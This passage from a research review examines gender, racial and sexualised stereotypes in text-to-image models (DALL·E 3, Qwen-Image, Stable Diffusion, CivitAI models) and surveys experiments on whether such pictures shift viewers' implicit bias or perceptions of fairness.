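| "poor person" | Distressed Black men |
| "poor Western person" | People still distressed |
| "poor resilient Western person" | Still only men |
| "poor woman" | Distressed Black women |
| "poor Western happy woman" | Exaggerated happiness |
| "poor Western resilient woman" | More balanced pictures |

Some stereotypes took four or five attempts to remove, and others remained. Elhosary tried repeatedly to get pictures of hostages without guns, but could only get the gun to point downwards. Corrections could also introduce a new stereotype. A picture of a poor family in a food line showed them with dark skin and tattered clothes, but when Elhosary added "hopeful" to the prompt, the family became well groomed, with lighter skin and blue eyes.

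Elhosary recommends detailed prompts, requests for diversity and positive words such as "resilient". The study gives examples where each worked, but no success rates, because its coding did not allow a systematic comparison of these prompts with neutral ones. Elhosary attributes the stereotypes to DALL·E 3's training data. Automatic rewriting of the prompts could also have contributed, since the records list the prompts as typed.

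### Requests that contradict the default

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) do report success rates in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. They wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, with each set describing one scene. The neutral prompt leaves an attribute open, another requests the stereotypical attribute, and the third requests its opposite. For example, the neutral prompt describes a person sprinting on a track, and the other two call the runner Black or White. The researchers made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, and a second model judged which attribute each picture showed.

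Neutral prompts produced the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. The stereotype rate is high partly because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. Comparing the two explicit requests is more informative.

| Qwen-Image's default in the scene | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded |
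|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 72% | 48% |
| No neutral picture showed the stereotype | about 38% | about 38% |
| All three neutral pictures showed it | 97% | 54% |

In scenes with the strongest default, 31% of the pictures showed the stereotype even though the prompt specified its opposite. Qwen-Image depicted a man in every sampled picture for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

Some of the gap between 97% and 54% comes from how the researchers grouped the scenes. If all three neutral pictures showed an attribute, the model can draw it and the judge can recognise it, whereas the opposite attribute may be hard to show in any picture. The grouping wouldn't explain why so many failures showed the stereotype. The pattern also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers didn't use to choose the scenes. Its gap grew from zero in scenes without a default to 59 points in scenes with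 the strongest default.

Newer commercial models also default to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how strongly a picture made from a neutral prompt shows the stereotype, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2. The test of explicit requests covered only Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, so the commercial models may be better at following such requests.

The four-cell comparison assumes that prompts for women produce pictures of women. If a model sometimes returns a man for "a woman convicted of theft", researchers should report how often. If they discard those pictures, they keep only the ones in which the prompt overrode the model's default of showing a man, and the women in them may look unusual.

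Dai and colleagues also tested whether a language model could remove stereotypes by rewriting the neutral prompts. They scored the results with

S = 100 × average of Y × (1 − b/5)

where b is the stereotype rating and Y is 1 if the picture still shows the requested scene and 0 if it doesn't. General instructions to make the picture less stereotypical lowered the average rating from 3.4 to 3.0, but fewer pictures matched the scene, and S fell by 0.8 points. Among the pictures that still matched, the published averages imply that the rating fell only from about 3.4 to 3.3. For the mover, the rewriter added "dressed in work attire" and left gender open. It had added clothes without dealing with the stereotype.

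When the researchers told the rewriter which stereotype to avoid, S rose by 8.6 points. With a different judge model, the rating still fell but S did not improve significantly. A product's rewriter would have to identify the relevant stereotype without being told. With "convicted", it might guard against darker skin but miss a difference in how women are dressed.

### Corrections that bring in new stereotypes

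Correcting an image through its prompt can also change things that nobody asked to change. de Groote and Riccio call these changes "secondary biases" in *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, for which they watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3. One artist asked for a female AI research expert and got polished young white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Adding "Japanese" to a detailed version of the prompt changed the woman's ethnicity but also made it dark outside the office, which the artist connected with a stereotype of Japanese overwork.

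Another artist described a tired café owner and varied only her background. The blonde women often smiled and posed despite the word "tired", while the Gambian and Latin American women did not smile and focused on their work. A third artist asked for a gay man, and the model kept producing muscular ones. When the artist asked for a different body type, the figures became more naked.

Each artist made at most ten pictures, and every attempt produced a new image, so chance could explain the dark window. The comparison of café owners is more persuasive because the artist repeated the same scene with different women. Adding "fully clothed" to a prompt about a convicted woman might correct her clothing but change her expression or the setting, so anyone testing a correction should also measure features that the correction doesn't mention.

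### Customised models and what users request

A sexualised picture online may be what the user asked for. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 40 million pictures and 230,000 models from CivitAI, a website where people share customised image models and the pictures they make with them. The share of pictures the site rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. In a sample, women outnumbered men by about six to one, and 85% of the pictures of women had this rating, compared with 74% of the pictures of men. Some of that difference may come from classifiers that wrongly flag pictures of women more often.

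These figures reflect both what users want and what the models tend to produce. The tags that people attach to their models reflect more clearly what users want. Of the models tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man".

To see what the models add to a prompt, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded standalone models the single word "woman" or "man", with the same starting noise and settings. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, on which most of these models are based, showed the same difference less strongly. The prompts mentioned neither nudity nor clothing, so both came from the models. But the test was small, with ten related models and one starting noise. Users had also chosen these models, and downloading a model known for nudes is itself a way of requesting them.

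Captions may make the problem worse. People who customise a model often use software to caption their training pictures. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning system for about 11,000 popular models, and more than 70% of these matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime picture site with many sexually explicit tags. A maker who wants only a particular drawing style could introduce sexual associations this way.

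The results don't apply directly to mainstream products, which have different training data and stricter filters. Wagner and Cetinic also didn't test crime words. A customised model that shows an undressed figure for "woman" may do the same for "a woman convicted of theft", in which case the mention of a conviction may have had no effect on the image.

### Whether biased pictures change viewers' associations

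Measuring pictures can't show how they affect the people who see them. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,881 participants in the United States, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each. The list included objects such as books and, in most groups, 12 occupations such as physicist and nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the workers pictured were women.

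Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. Someone who is faster when words for men share a key with words like "genius" gets a positive score. The last column of the table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's average score and that of the group that saw only objects.

| Study | Workers in the pictures | Average score | Difference |
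|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, objects only | 0.20 | |
| 1 | All fit the stereotype | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 1 | Three of four fit it | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| 1 | Half women, half men | 0.22 | +0.07 |
| 1 | All contradict it | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| 2 | None, objects only | 0.15 | |
| 2 | All contradict it | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| 3 | None, objects only | 0.14 | |
| 3 | Half women, half men | 0.17 | +0.08 |
| 3 | All contradict it | 0.17 | +0.08 |

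Stereotypical pictures did not increase the bias. The 95% range for the most stereotypical set includes increases of up to 0.16 standard deviations, so a small effect remains possible. Participants saw only 48 pictures of workers, and their bias was already fairly strong, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of years of exposure.

Pictures that contradicted the stereotype reduced the bias significantly in the first study. In the second, the reduction was significant only compared with people who had seen no pictures (0.21 standard deviations, p = .049), and in the third it disappeared. Averaging the three comparisons with the objects-only groups gives a reduction of about 0.11, with a 95% range from a reduction of 0.23 to an increase of 0.01, so the effect is probably small, if it exists. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants in February 2025 may have been worn out by political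 news, but they did not test this.

None of the conditions had a significant effect on participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance. When asked how a generator should behave, 44% preferred it to match the real share of women in each job and 32% preferred equal numbers of women and men. Only 4% chose pictures that contradict the stereotype, the type that had reduced bias in the first study.

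Other experiments did find that stereotypical pictures increase bias. AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six pictures and then asked a question about the group shown. Stereotypical Stable Diffusion XL pictures led to more biased answers than no pictures in three of four studies, while more inclusive pictures reduced bias in all four. The question came immediately after a few pictures of one subject, so participants may have answered partly from what they had just seen. Stanford University (2024) described an experiment in which people who looked up occupations on Google Images themselves showed more gender bias than people who read text about them, and some bias remained three days later.

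The experiment by Sim and colleagues varied only which people appeared in the pictures. Every prompt asked for "a photo of the face", and a researcher checked all the pictures for sexual content and removed one that was questionable. The null result is therefore not evidence that revealing clothes, a tilted head or a smaller face have no effect on viewers.

### Whether viewers notice

Bias is hard to see in one picture. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from the German research institute bidt, points out that viewers cannot tell from one picture of a group of young doctors how often older doctors appear, so they would need to compare many pictures. The article also reports preliminary findings that people consider AI fairer than human creators.

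Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, tested whether 495 participants judged pictures differently when told that AI, rather than people, had made them. The AI label made pictures of college students seem less biased. For pictures of older people, it had no such effect but increased moral outrage. If the researchers divided participants evenly into four groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a smaller effect on how biased the pictures of older people seemed.

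AlDahoul and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' answers between pictures described as the work of AI and those described as the work of an artist. This is compatible with the finding that an AI label made some pictures seem fairer, because that finding concerns how biased the pictures seem, not what viewers believe afterwards. Together, the results suggest that an AI label is an unreliable warning.

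### Police officers, and the missing test of convicted people

The viewer experiment closest to criminal justice is in *AI-generated human stimuli for experimental social science*, which used three generated police officers for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and three body types. A nationally representative sample of 513 Americans made five evaluations each, or about 36 per officer. They accurately recognised the intended race, gender and body type. Ratings of warmth varied with the officer's gender, and muscular officers were judged more favourably than heavy ones.

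This supports the idea that unrequested details can matter to viewers, because body type affected how competent the figures seemed even though they all had the same job. If a generator gave convicted women and men different builds, viewers might judge them differently too. But people may judge offenders by different standards than they apply to police officers, and the study concerned first impressions rather than decisions.

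None of these experiments used pictures of convicted people, so they provide no evidence that generated pictures of offenders affect jurors, sentencing or policing. A direct test could show viewers generated women and men, each with and without the details that a crime word tends to add, and ask how dangerous or blameworthy each person seems. This would measure only survey ratings. Jurors also hear evidence and see the actual defendant, so researchers would have to test separately whether a generated picture still affects jurors' judgments.
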